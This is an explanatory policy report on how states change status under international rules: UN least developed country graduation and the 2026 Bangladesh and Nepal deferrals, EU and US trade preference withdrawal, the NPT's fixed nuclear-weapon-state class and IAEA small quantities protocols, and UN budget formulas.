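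The Assembly had postponed five earlier exits, each by three years. The Maldives and Samoa got more time after tsunamis, Vanuatu after a cyclone, and Angola after a fall in the oil price. Solomon Islands got its extension in 2023, after natural disasters and unrest, and is now due to leave on 13 December 2027. Angola is no longer on the path to graduation, so an extension can become indefinite.

### How Bangladesh and Nepal won their delays

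Bangladesh is far past the thresholds. LightCastle Partners reports income of $2,921 per person, more than twice the updated threshold of $1,346, and scores of 79.4 on human assets and 23.7 on vulnerability. In 2024 the UN Committee for Development Policy agreed that Bangladesh did not need extra time beyond 2026.

Business groups nevertheless campaigned in 2025 for a delay, and some wanted six years, according to Apparel Resources. The interim government decided not to ask for one (Khatun, 2026, *Deferring Bangladesh’s LDC graduation and the road ahead*). A newly elected government took office on 17 February 2026 and asked for a three-year delay the next day.

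The committee can assess such a request under a crisis procedure, in which it looks for unforeseen shocks. Bangladesh cited nine. The committee had already considered four of them in 2024, including the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and found that they did not justify a delay. The other five were new or had worsened. The most serious was probably the war in Iran, which threatened Bangladesh's supplies of liquefied natural gas, 78% of which come from Qatar. That war cannot have prompted the request, although it strengthened the case, because it began on 28 February, ten days after Bangladesh sent its letter.

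The committee found that an extension would be appropriate if Bangladesh made significant progress on domestic reforms. But it thought a period shorter than three years "would appear more conducive for a sustainable graduation", according to The Financial Express' *UN CDP suggests shorter deferral* (2026). Bangladesh's government described the assessment as a positive response to its request.

Nepal, also under a new government, asked on 15 May to delay its graduation. An official told The Kathmandu Post that the reasons included lost trade preferences, tensions in West Asia, pressure from companies, and Bangladesh's request (*Nepal will seek delayed LDC graduation citing economic constraints*, 2026). The committee supported an extension linked to a plan with clear deadlines, according to the United Nations' *Nepal graduation status* page.

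On 21 July ECOSOC recommended that the Assembly act before November. Uruguay introduced the resolution for the Group of 77 and China, a large coalition of developing countries, and the Assembly adopted it by voice vote, giving both countries the full three-year deferral. Nobody objected, and France, Canada and the EU supported it while urging Bangladesh to proceed with its reforms, according to bdnews24.com's *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* (2026). Bangladesh's own foreign minister chaired the session as that year's president of the Assembly.

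### Was the delay justified?

The main argument for waiting is the size of the potential loss. LightCastle Partners cites a UN trade agency model in which Bangladesh's exports fall by 28% if it moves from the EU's LDC scheme to the standard one for developing countries. Bangladesh also faces stronger competition from Vietnam, whose exports to the EU become tariff-free in January 2027. Prothom Alo's *LDC graduation* reports that a readiness assessment found crises and political instability had "seriously disrupted" the preparations.

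But the EU would have kept its duty-free scheme open until late 2029 even if Bangladesh had graduated on time. The extension moves that date to late 2032, so it helps only if Bangladesh uses the extra years to become more competitive. The early signs were poor. The share of bank loans in default or close to it rose from 30.6% in December 2025 to 32.3% in March 2026, and tax revenue fell to about 6.8% of GDP. These serious problems are largely domestic and much older than the latest shocks. The tax authority, for example, had missed its original revenue target 14 years running.

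The committee also thought that a country that stays on the list, and so keeps its preferences, has less reason to move beyond the industries that depend on them, which in Bangladesh means mostly clothing. The committee warned that the extension should speed up reforms rather than delay them, according to The Daily Star's *LDC graduation*.

Nepal had a better case on income, which was still around the threshold. The World Bank also projected growth of only 2.3% for its last fiscal year. Its officials' forecasts are harder to believe. They warned that graduation could affect employment in productive sectors by as much as 35%, according to IANS's *UN extends Nepal, Bangladesh’s LDC graduation preparatory period to 2029* (2026). A 2022 study by the International Trade Centre, a joint agency of the UN and the WTO, estimated that tariff changes would reduce Nepal's exports by 4.3%.

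There is no penalty for failing to meet the reform conditions. If Bangladesh still meets the criteria in 2029, it is due to graduate whether or not it has repaired its banks. The committee has said it will not support another extension, but it only advises the Assembly, which has just granted a longer extension than the committee preferred.

### What the long wait achieves

Recent cases have usually taken longer than the six years or so that the rules require.

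| Country | First met the criteria | Exit, actual or scheduled | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhutan | 2015 | 2023 | 8 |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | 2015 | 2024 | 9 |
| Solomon Islands | 2015 | 2027 | 12 |
| Nepal | 2015 | 2029 | 14 |
| Laos | 2018 | 2026 | 8 |
| Bangladesh | 2018 | 2029 | 11 |
| Cambodia | 2021 | 2029 | 8 |
| Senegal | 2021 | 2029 | 8 |

The typical figure is eight or nine years, and it would be higher if the table included countries with no date, such as Tuvalu.

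The second review stops some countries from leaving too early. Zambia met the criteria in 2021 but is not on the path to graduation today. None of the nine graduates has returned to the list, whereas many of IDA's graduates returned to IDA. This comparison makes the UN's record look somewhat better than it is, because five of its nine graduates left only in 2017 or later, and a country would have to fall below all three entry thresholds to return.

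A less obvious drawback of long notice is that a country is quite likely to suffer a recession, a disaster or a change of government within five years, and any of these can reopen the decision. Neither of the governments that asked for a delay in 2026 had been in office when the Assembly set the date. Postponement also did little harm to any single importer.

An earlier exit followed by a longer transition would give exporters the same time to adjust. If Bangladesh had left the list in 2024 and kept its EU access until 2029, its exporters would have had duty-free entry for as long as under the 2026 timetable. But to get more time, its government would have had to persuade each importing country separately instead of winning one vote in the General Assembly.

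## When do importers withdraw trade preferences from countries and products?

The European Union withdraws its tariff preferences from a country that the World Bank has classed as upper-middle or high income for three years in a row. It also withdraws them from a country's exports of one product group, such as plastics, when that country supplies too large a share of what the EU buys in that group from all the countries in its scheme. American law sets a higher income limit and a cap on each product, and gives the president broad power to remove a country for other reasons. But the programme lapsed at the end of 2020, and Congress appears not to have renewed it.

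Both schemes belong to the Generalised System of Preferences (GSP), under which rich importers charge lower tariffs on goods from developing countries without asking for tariff cuts in return. Each importer sets the terms in its own law and can change them without anyone's agreement, so it also decides when a country or product loses preferences, whatever status the country declares at the WTO.

### How the EU removes a country

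The EU still grants trade preferences under a regulation from 2012. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1395* (2026) will replace it on 1 January 2027. The new regulation will give 65 countries reduced or zero tariffs for the next decade, according to the European Commission's *New Generalised Scheme of Preferences approved for application in 2027* (2026).

Under both regulations, a country loses the standard preferences after the World Bank has classed it as upper-middle-income or higher for three consecutive years. The upper-middle-income class began at about $4,500 per person in 2025. The latest country to meet this test is Indonesia, which was in that class in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In September 2025 the Commission therefore adopted an act to end Indonesia's standard preferences on 1 January 2027 (the European Commission's *Amending Annexes II, IV and VII to Regulation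 (EU) No 978/2012* (2025)).

This comes close to an automatic rule. An outside body supplies the indicator, the three-year wait tests whether the change lasts, and Indonesia is notified but has no vote. Under the final text of the new regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Applying a generalised scheme of tariff preferences* (2026), a removal takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within two months.

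The new regulation also counts a country's exit date from an earlier event. At present a country leaves one year after the removal decision enters into force, so it gains extra time if the Commission is slow. From 2027 a country will leave on 1 January of the second year after the year in which it failed the test. One that fails in July 2027 should therefore leave on 1 January 2029, however long the decision takes.

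A country also leaves the standard scheme if it signs a trade agreement with the EU that gives it equal or better terms, but it keeps its GSP preferences for two more years while its exporters adapt.

### How the EU removes a product

The EU sorts goods into sections, such as plastics or machinery. A country loses its preferences for a section, but keeps the rest, if its average sales to the EU in that section over three years exceed a threshold share of the EU's imports from all GSP countries in that section. The general threshold is now 57%, according to the European Parliament's *Review of the Generalised Scheme of Preferences (GSP) Regulation*, and it falls to 47% in 2027.

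| Sections | Threshold from 2027 |
|---|---|
| Most sections | 47% |
| Textiles, and clothing | 37% each |
| Live plants and flowers; oils and fats; minerals | 17.5% each |

Suppose the EU imports plastics worth an average of €4.5 billion a year from all GSP countries, and €2.3 billion of that comes from one country. That country's share is 51%, so it would keep its preferences under the present threshold but lose them under the new one. The ordinary tariff on polyethylene, a common plastic, is 6.5%, and the scheme reduces it by 3.5 percentage points. Losing the preferences would therefore raise the duty on a €100,000 shipment from €3,000 to €6,500.

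A country's share can also rise without its exports growing. If another country that sells €1 billion of plastics leaves the scheme because of its income, the total falls to €3.5 billion and the first country's share rises to 66%. The regulation therefore lets the Commission adjust the thresholds when the list of countries changes. The general threshold was 17.5% in 2012, and the Commission raised it to 57% after China and other large exporters left.

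*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1909* (2025), the current list of suspensions, covers twelve product sections for India, four for Indonesia and one for Kenya. India's include plastics, machinery, motor vehicles and textiles, but not clothing. The European Commission used trade figures from 2021 to 2023 to decide which preferences to suspend from 2026 to 2028, so even the newest data would be five years old by the end of 2028. The new regulation requires a new list from January 2027, so this one will probably end early.

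Suspensions can also end. The Commission reviews the list every three years, and an Indian official quoted by New Kerala said leather had regained its preferences.

Product graduation does not apply to the least developed countries or to GSP+, a more generous scheme for poor countries with few kinds of exports. GSP+ countries pay no tariff on most goods if they ratify and carry out 32 conventions on subjects including labour rights and the environment. Bangladesh might want to join GSP+ when its duty-free access as a least developed country ends. But a separate safeguard removes clothing preferences from any country, other than a least developed one, that supplies more than 37% of the EU's clothing imports from GSP countries and more than 6% of its total clothing imports. Bangladesh would probably exceed both limits, so it could qualify for GSP+ and still pay the full tariff on clothing,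 its main export.

The fastest trigger in the new regulation concerns rice. If a country's rice exports to the EU exceed their ten-year average by 45% at any point in a year, the Commission must restore the ordinary tariff immediately and impose a quota for the following year. It does not have to investigate whether the imports have harmed anyone. Cambodia's average for 2027 is 216,047 tonnes, so its trigger is about 313,000 tonnes. The rule is meant to protect European rice growers and applies to Cambodia and Myanmar, both least developed countries, so it is not really graduation. Still, it shows that governments will accept a trigger that works within months when they control both the data and the consequence.

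### The American limits

The U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties* sets "competitive need limits" for products. A country loses duty-free treatment for a product if, in one calendar year, it sells the United States more than a set value of it or supplies at least half of all American imports of it. The president must end the preference by 1 November of the following year. The value limit was $75 million in 1996 and rises by $5 million a year, reaching $225 million in 2026.

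A country that exceeds the limit loses the preference on all its sales of the product, not only on those above the limit, so the duty jumps sharply at that point. If the ordinary tariff is 5%, annual sales of $225 million would incur no duty, but sales of $226 million would incur $11.3 million.

The limits do not apply to the least developed or sub-Saharan African beneficiaries, and the 50% test does not apply if no American company has recently made a competing product. The president can also waive the limits after asking the US International Trade Commission whether the waiver would hurt an American industry. The president must give great weight to whether the country opens its own markets and protects intellectual property, so a waiver can become part of a trade bargain.

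A country can regain the preference if its sales were within both limits in the previous year. The same limits apply to losing and regaining the preference, whereas the UN list of least developed countries is kept stable by a margin between its thresholds for joining and leaving. A product could therefore lose its preference, sell less because of the tariff, qualify again, and then exceed a limit again.

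The U.S. Code's *Designation of beneficiary developing countries* provides two ways to end a whole country's preferences. If the president determines that a country has become "high income" by the World Bank's definition, its preferences must end on 1 January of the second year after the determination. This rule has no three-year test, but its income threshold was about $14,000 per person in 2025, roughly three times the EU's. The president may also remove a country at any income level, after considering factors that include its development, its treatment of workers and the access it gives to American goods. The president must give Congress and the country 60 days' notice.

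### From the Asian exporters to India

The United States used the discretionary power for its largest graduation. In January 1988 the Reagan administration announced that Hong Kong, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan would lose their preferences because they had developed and could compete without them. The four supplied more than half of the imports that entered under the programme. They lost their preferences in January 1989, and their consent was not required. South Korea still claimed developing status at the WTO thirty years later.

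President Trump used the same power for a different purpose in June 2019, when he removed India because it had not assured the United States of "equitable and reasonable access" to its markets. He acted after complaints from American dairy and medical-device producers. India was the programme's largest beneficiary, with about $6 billion of exports under it in 2018, but its income was only about $2,000 per person. It had not outgrown any development test, so its removal was not graduation. A few weeks earlier, Trump had graduated Turkey on the ground that its economy had developed enough.

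Every remaining beneficiary lost its preferences at once when Congress let the programme expire on 31 December 2020. Congress has to renew the programme periodically, and had done so 14 times since 1974, according to CSIS's *Retooling U.S. Trade to Meet the China Challenge*. In June 2024, more than 300 companies and associations asked senators to renew it, the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported. In 2026 Congress extended a separate programme for Africa to the end of the year, according to the White House's *To Implement Certain Provisions in the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026*. The graduation rules for the general programme remain in law, but there are no preferences to withdraw under them while the programme is lapsed.

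### What WTO law requires of the importer

A WTO member must normally charge all other members the same tariffs. A 1979 decision called the Enabling Clause lets rich members charge developing countries less if the preferences are "non-discriminatory". It was unclear whether this meant identical treatment for every developing country.

India challenged the EU's tariff preferences in a case known as *EC – Tariff Preferences*. The EU was giving extra tariff cuts to twelve countries, including Pakistan and Colombia, to help them fight the drug trade. India had to compete with Pakistani goods that faced lower tariffs, especially textiles. A WTO panel decided in 2003 that the EU had to give all developing countries the same preferences, with few exceptions.

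The WTO's Appellate Body disagreed in April 2004. It held that an importer may treat developing countries differently if their needs differ, but must offer the same terms to all those that share the same need. The importer must also judge that need by an objective standard, such as wide recognition of the need in WTO agreements or other international instruments. The EU still lost because its scheme was a closed list, with no criteria for choosing the twelve countries, and another country with an equally serious drug problem could not join unless the EU amended the law. In 2005 the EU replaced the scheme with GSP+, which is open to any country that meets the published conditions.

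The ruling concerned extra preferences and did not decide when an importer may graduate a country. But its reasoning favours a test such as the World Bank's income classes, which the importer does not control and which treats countries with the same income alike. The new EU regulation follows the same reasoning in excluding richer developing countries "to prevent unjustified discrimination", on the grounds that they do not share the needs of poorer ones.

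### What happens after a country loses preferences

Losing preferences seems to reduce exports, but not by much on average. Shushanik Hakobyan's *GSP Expiration and Declining Exports from Developing Countries* (2020) estimates that an earlier lapse of the American programme, for most of 2011, reduced the average beneficiary's exports to the United States by about 3% that year. A lapse is useful for research because it affects every beneficiary at once, including those whose exports are not growing. But the estimate probably understates the effect of graduation, because Congress had usually refunded the duties after earlier lapses, which gave importers a reason to wait instead of finding new suppliers.

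The evidence from the longer lapse is cruder. The companies that wrote to the Senate said they had paid at least $3.7 billion in duties on GSP products between January 2021 and April 2024. They wanted refunds, so they had an interest in a large figure, but it suggests that much of the trade continued at the full tariff.

The stakes in a product graduation can be smaller still. India's commerce ministry calculated that the new EU suspensions would affect €1.66 billion of the €12.9 billion in trade eligible for preferences, or 2.66% of all India's exports to the EU, according to The Free Press Journal's *EU GSP Suspension Impacts Only 2.66% Of India's Exports To Bloc*. If all the affected goods lost a tariff reduction of 3.5 percentage points, the extra tariffs would be about €58 million a year. Some goods had entered duty-free under the scheme, and those with an ordinary tariff above 3.5%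 lost a larger reduction. The ministry was responding to public criticism when it gave its figures, and an average is a poor guide to the effect on a firm whose only product is on the list.

Losing preferences may also change a country's own trade policy. Çağlar Özden and Eric Reinhardt (2005), in *The Perversity of Preferences*, compared 154 developing countries from 1976 to 2000 and found that those the United States had removed from its preference programme adopted more liberal trade policies than those that stayed in. They suggest that exporters with free access to a rich market have little reason to oppose protection at home, but that once they lose that access, they want their government to negotiate, which requires it to offer tariff cuts in return.

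The effect of removal is hard to isolate because the United States removed successful exporters, which may have been about to open their markets anyway. Hong Kong and Singapore were already among the world's most open economies, and Washington was pressing South Korea and Taiwan to liberalise while withdrawing their preferences. Özden and Reinhardt used statistical corrections for this and tried several measures of trade policy, but the small number of removals limits how well the corrections work. Their result also concerns the removal of whole countries, and a government that loses preferences for plastics alone has much less reason to rethink its trade policy.

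### Graduating one sector at a time

Every rule in the earlier sections classifies whole countries, so the parties argue over whether China or India is "developed". The EU's product test avoids that question. India can be poor and still sell more machinery to the EU than all the other GSP countries combined, and the test withdraws preferences only for products where India no longer seems to need them. Less is at stake in each decision, so a government has less reason to fight it, and the suspension can end without anyone declaring that the country has become poor again.

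The test has real weaknesses. The sections are broad, so a country that dominates in one kind of electrical equipment can lose its preferences for all other machinery too. The indicator also measures a country's share among GSP exporters, which is not the same as its ability to compete with China or Germany. Kenya is on the list because it sells a lot of cut flowers, although it is much poorer than Indonesia. (The practical effect is small, because a trade agreement in force since July 2024 lets Kenyan flowers into the EU tariff-free.)

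An importer that writes the rule alone can set thresholds to suit itself, and the EU's thresholds also reflect European interests. The EU argues that graduation makes room for poorer exporters, but it set a lower threshold for textiles and clothing, which it classes as sensitive for its own producers.

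## What happens to a state that acquires nuclear weapons after the treaty's cut-off date?

The state's legal class does not change. Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), only a state that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea cannot enter that class, however many weapons they build. Yet the same regime has one of the most automatic graduation rules in any international agreement, which applies to states with almost no nuclear material. These states are exempt from most inspections until their holdings pass published limits or they decide to build a nuclear plant.

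### Two classes and a fixed date

The definition is in Article IX(3) of the treaty (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*). Five states meet it: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. China first tested a nuclear weapon in October 1964, about two years before the cut-off date.

Nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. All other parties promise not to make or acquire them. They must also accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody is diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Both classes promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

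The ozone and climate regimes place heavier duties on the more developed group, but the NPT lets the more capable group keep its weapons and does not require it to accept safeguards. A state that moved up to that group would shed its two most demanding obligations, so a threshold that stayed open would have rewarded states for testing. The drafters avoided this by setting the cut-off 18 months before the treaty opened for signature, so that no state could still qualify by testing quickly.

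To count as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, a state must have both "manufactured and exploded" a device. An explosion is a convenient indicator because it is hard to hide or dispute, but it misses a country that builds weapons without testing them. Most analysts believe Israel had its first weapons by about 1967, but it has never openly tested one or confirmed that it has any. India called its 1974 explosion peaceful, but that makes no difference because the definition also covers any "other nuclear explosive device".

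### Why nobody can reopen the class

Because the cut-off date has passed, only an amendment could admit another state as a nuclear-weapon state. Under Article VIII, a conference to consider an amendment has to meet only if a third of the parties, now 64 of 191, request one. A majority of all parties, at least 96, must then approve the amendment, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every other party that was on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the proposal was circulated. The amendment takes effect once a majority that meets the same conditions has ratified it, and it binds only the parties that ratify it.

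The Board has 35 members, according to Reuters' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks, diplomats say* (2026). The five nuclear-weapon states normally have seats, as does India, which has no vote on treaty amendments because it is not a party. More than 30 governments can therefore veto an amendment, first at the vote and again at ratification. If 150 parties ratified an amendment to admit India but one Board member's parliament refused, the amendment would fail. Under the climate convention, by contrast, a three-quarters vote can at least adopt a change to the lists.

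Board members rarely all agree on contentious issues. In June 2026 only 21 of the 35 voted for a resolution telling Iran to declare its enriched uranium. The parties have never amended the NPT.

### India, Pakistan and South Africa

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so they have not broken it. India and Pakistan both tested weapons in May 1998, and on 6 June the Security Council adopted resolution 1172, which urged both countries to end their weapons programmes and join the NPT. As the United Nations reported at the time, the resolution also recalled that under the treaty they "cannot have the status of a nuclear-weapon State". This created no new rule, but it made clear that the tests had not changed either country's status under the treaty.

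Neither country disarmed. The United States imposed sanctions on both, then lifted most of them in 2001, when it wanted help in Afghanistan.

A state that acquires nuclear weapons after the cut-off date can join the treaty only by giving them up. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, without testing any, and dismantled them before joining in July 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. President F. W. de Klerk did not disclose the programme until March 1993. IAEA inspectors then examined the records and sites and found no sign that material was missing. South Africa joined on the same terms as a country that had never built a bomb, and its former weapons brought it no higher status or penalty under the treaty.

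### North Korea's withdrawal and Iran's position

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 and suspended it on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it revived the notice and announced that its withdrawal would be complete the next day.

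Critics replied that Article X has no procedure for pausing a notice, so North Korea had to start again. Even if so, a new three-month notice period would have ended in April 2003, more than three years before its first nuclear test. A more serious objection is that a state should not be able to break its obligations and then escape the consequences by leaving. The IAEA had found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement in 1993. But Article X lets the withdrawing state decide whether extraordinary events justify leaving, and gives nobody the power to overrule it.

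The parties have never settled whether North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty was valid. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, writes that the United Nations does not recognise it as legitimate. The UN's count of 191 parties also suggests this. The 193 UN members, the Holy See and Palestine make 195 states. Four of them (India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan) never joined, so the total is 191 only if North Korea is still included. Including it may be more a way of avoiding the question than of answering it. The IAEA explains in *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) that it counts the documents by which states have joined.

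Whether North Korea is still a party to the NPT matters less than it might seem. If it is, it is a non-nuclear-weapon state in clear breach of the treaty. If it has left, it is outside the treaty, like India. After North Korea's first test in October 2006, the Security Council ordered it, in resolution 1718, to abandon its weapons and act in accordance with the obligations of NPT parties. The Council also demanded that it both retract its withdrawal and return to the treaty, which is consistent with either view of its membership.

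Iran is still a party to the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Enriching uranium does not change that status, and building a bomb would not either. In June 2026, the EU told the IAEA's Board that Iran's safeguards agreement "remains in force and cannot be suspended by Iran under any circumstances" (*EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026). In September, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States introduced another resolution on Iran's obligations under the agreement (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026).

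The parties' latest review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document for the third time in a row. One of the main obstacles was a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the United States insisted on this sentence and Iran refused to be singled out. Iran also objected to the removal of earlier language condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Negotiators also dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected.

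None of this changed any state's status. Article II already prohibits Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) quotes UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu as saying that the treaty's legal obligations remain.

### The 2008 exemption for India

India got some of the practical benefits of recognition, without a change to the treaty, through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries agree on common conditions for exporting nuclear materials and technology. The group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. From 1992, its members would supply a country other than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states only if all of that country's nuclear activities were under safeguards, a condition that no state with a weapons programme can meet.

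In 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to seek an exception for India. The group, which then had 45 members and decided by consensus, granted it on 6 September 2008. Members could now sell reactors and fuel to India for civilian plants under safeguards. In return, India made several commitments:

- It would separate its civilian plants from its military ones and put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards, including 14 of its 22 power reactors by 2014.
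- It would sign an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access, for the civilian plants.
- It would continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing.
- It would not sell enrichment or reprocessing technology, which can produce material for bombs, to states that lacked it.
- It would support talks on a treaty to end the production of such material.

Supporters of the deal with India, including Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, argued that it brought a large nuclear power closer to the rules. Most of India's reactors had been closed to inspectors, and no realistic policy would have made India disarm.

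Critics objected that India could import fuel for its power stations and save its own uranium for weapons. Suppose a country mines 400 tonnes of uranium a year and its power stations need 350. If it imports those 350 tonnes, all 400 tonnes from its mines become available to the military, even though inspectors can account for all the imports.

The group's members also disagreed about what should happen if India tested another nuclear weapon. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the countries that pressed for stricter conditions, but the group's decision does not automatically end trade after a test. American law does end the United States' own exemption for India in that case.

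The exemption also set a precedent, and Pakistan asked for similar treatment. China agreed to build Pakistan two more reactors, arguing that an agreement made before China joined the group in 2004 covered them. India applied to join the group in 2016, but China opposed admitting a country outside the NPT. The exemption named only India and set no criteria that other countries could meet. The WTO's judges found the same fault in the EU's closed list of twelve countries.

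### Should crossing the line bring recognition?

Because the treaty's cut-off date is fixed, states have no incentive to build a bomb in order to gain the legal right to one, and a non-nuclear-weapon state can be confident that its rival will never gain that right by building one. If the treaty instead recognised any state as a nuclear-weapon state ten years after its first test, a government that secretly broke its promises and tested a weapon would only have to withstand a decade of sanctions before the ban and the inspections stopped applying to it. Its neighbours could work out the same date and might start programmes of their own.

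The effect of denying legal status is harder to judge. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s, and today nine do. But military alliances, the cost of a programme and pressure from the great powers also held the number down. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 knowing they would not gain that status.

The main drawback of a closed class is that the treaty has no duties suited to the states outside it. India, Pakistan and Israel will not accept the duty to disarm, and the treaty has no lighter duties for states that intend to keep their weapons. They are therefore not bound by the promise not to help others acquire nuclear weapons, or by the promise to negotiate on disarmament. This gap had consequences when A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme, supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya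 and North Korea. Pakistan's government denied authorising the sales. In 2004 the Security Council required every state, including those outside the NPT, to outlaw the spread of nuclear weapons to private groups and to control exports, but that covers only part of what the treaty requires.

Critics of the treaty's closed class of nuclear-weapon states are probably right about the gap in duties, but admitting later nuclear powers to that class is a poor way to fill it. A separate protocol could bind these states not to spread weapons and to take part in disarmament talks, without calling them nuclear-weapon states. India's 2008 commitments did some of this, but India received a large trade benefit in exchange, and the next state to acquire nuclear weapons would expect one too.

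### The inspection relief that ends by itself

The NPT regime uses a measured criterion for states with very little nuclear material. A non-nuclear-weapon state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers all its nuclear material. If it has almost none, it can add a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the reporting and inspection procedures.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Guide for States with Small Quantities Protocols* (2013) lists the limits:

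| Material | Most that a state may have |
|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium together | 1 kilogram, with uranium weighted by enrichment |
| Natural uranium, and depleted uranium above 0.5% enrichment | 10 tonnes in total |
| Depleted uranium at 0.5% enrichment or less | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

Enrichment is the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction most easily. For uranium enriched to 20% or more, the IAEA multiplies the weight by the enrichment, so a state could have about 1.1 kilograms at 90%, a typical level for weapons (1.1 × 0.9 ≈ 1). Below 20%, it multiplies the weight by five times the square of the enrichment, so a state could have 125 kilograms of power-station fuel at 4% (125 × 5 × 0.04² = 1). At exactly 20%, both formulas give a limit of 5 kilograms.

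These limits leave plenty of room for ordinary uses. Hospitals use radiotherapy machines shielded with up to about 600 kilograms of depleted uranium each. A country could have 33 of the heaviest machines and stay under 20 tonnes.

The relief also ends when a state acquires a nuclear facility, such as a reactor or an enrichment plant. Once a state no longer qualifies, the suspended procedures apply again automatically, without a committee vote or a persistence test. The IAEA asks the state to rescind its protocol, but the relief ends even if the state refuses. This is possible because the state accepted the full duties when it signed the safeguards agreement, and the protocol only suspended them.

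The rule also allows for some technical change. If new methods make a previously unusable material usable for nuclear fuel, the IAEA can decide to count it towards the limits, so a state can lose the relief without acquiring anything new.

### The 2005 revision

The original small quantities protocol, from 1974, suspended the state's initial report on its nuclear material and the IAEA's right to inspect, so the IAEA could not check whether the state qualified. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia (2022), in *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols*, explain that the IAEA had to approve a protocol unless it had information that the state did not qualify. The IAEA's Board called this a weakness and approved a new text on 20 September 2005, which is in the IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006).

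| | 1974 text | 2005 text |
|---|---|---|
| Facility trigger | Nuclear material enters a facility | The state decides to build or authorise a facility |
| Notice to the IAEA | At least 180 days before material enters | As soon as the state decides |
| Initial report | Suspended | Required |
| Inspections | Suspended | Allowed, to check reports and investigate concerns |

Moving the trigger matters because a reactor takes years to build. Under the old text, a government could finish the plant and keep its relief until the first nuclear material went in. The new text applies full safeguards before construction starts. The trigger still depends on the state being honest about its decision, but inspectors now have a better chance of discovering that it has lied.

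Saudi Arabia gave up its relief voluntarily, before the automatic trigger applied. It had the 1974 text and kept its relief while building a small research reactor near Riyadh, because the reactor contained no fuel. The IAEA had been asking for a change for years, according to The Algemeiner's *Saudi Arabia Says It Plans Tougher IAEA Checks on Its Nuclear Activities*. The government announced in September 2023 that it would give up the protocol, and submitted its request in July 2024, VOA (2024) reported. The protocol ended on 31 December 2024, according to the IAEA's *An agreement by Exchange of Letters with the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. Saudi Arabia probably lost little by moving early, since loading the reactor would have ended the relief anyway.

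Replacing the old text has taken much longer than adopting the new rule, because each state with an existing protocol had to agree to the change. In April 2022, 26 of the 96 states with working protocols still had the 1974 version. By 30 June 2025 the number had fallen to 13. Cyprus, Mongolia, Oman, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia had adopted the new text in the preceding year. Some of the delay is probably administrative, since many of these countries have no nuclear activities and few officials who know the subject. According to Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, a quarter of states with working protocols had not named a contact for safeguards at the end of 2021.

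The IAEA can keep asking the remaining states to accept the new text, but it cannot impose it on them. It has stopped drawing annual conclusions about whether their nuclear material remains in peaceful use.

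## Where are states reclassified by formula?

The United Nations recalculates every member's share of its budget by formula every three years. A WTO agreement ends a poor country's right to subsidise exports after its income passes $1,000 per person, and donor governments remove a country from their list of aid recipients after three years of high income. From 1 January 2027, a country's share of air traffic in 2018 will help determine whether airlines flying there must offset their emissions. Governments don't need to hold a new vote on each country these formulas reclassify, although they still argue over the method, timing and exceptions.

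### The UN scale of assessments

The scale of assessments sets the percentage of the UN's regular budget that each of its 193 members pays. A committee of 18 experts prepares it in four steps, which the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024) describes:

1. Average each country's national income, in dollars, over the latest three years of data and, separately, over the latest six. The committee runs the rest of the calculation once for each period and averages the two results.
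2. If the country is below the World Bank's high-income line, subtract 12.5% of its foreign debt from each year's income, on the assumption that it repays the debt over eight years. Its share of the world total is its starting share.
3. Compare its income per person with the world average, which was $11,473 for the six-year period. A country below the average gets a discount equal to 80% of its percentage shortfall, so one at half the average pays 40% less. Countries above the average cover the cost, which adds 13.6% to their shares.
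4. Apply the limits. No member pays less than 0.001% or more than 22%, and no least developed country pays more than 0.01%.

Most of this is gradual, but the third step has a threshold at which a country's share jumps. For example, a country with 1% of the world's debt-adjusted income and $11,400 per person would get a tiny discount and pay 0.995% of the budget. At $11,500 per person, it would help pay for other countries' discounts, and its share would be 1.136%. An increase of less than 1% in its income per person would raise its bill by 14%. Before 1979, all members shared the cost of the discounts, which made the jump smaller, but a country slightly below the average could pay more towards the discounts than it saved from its own.

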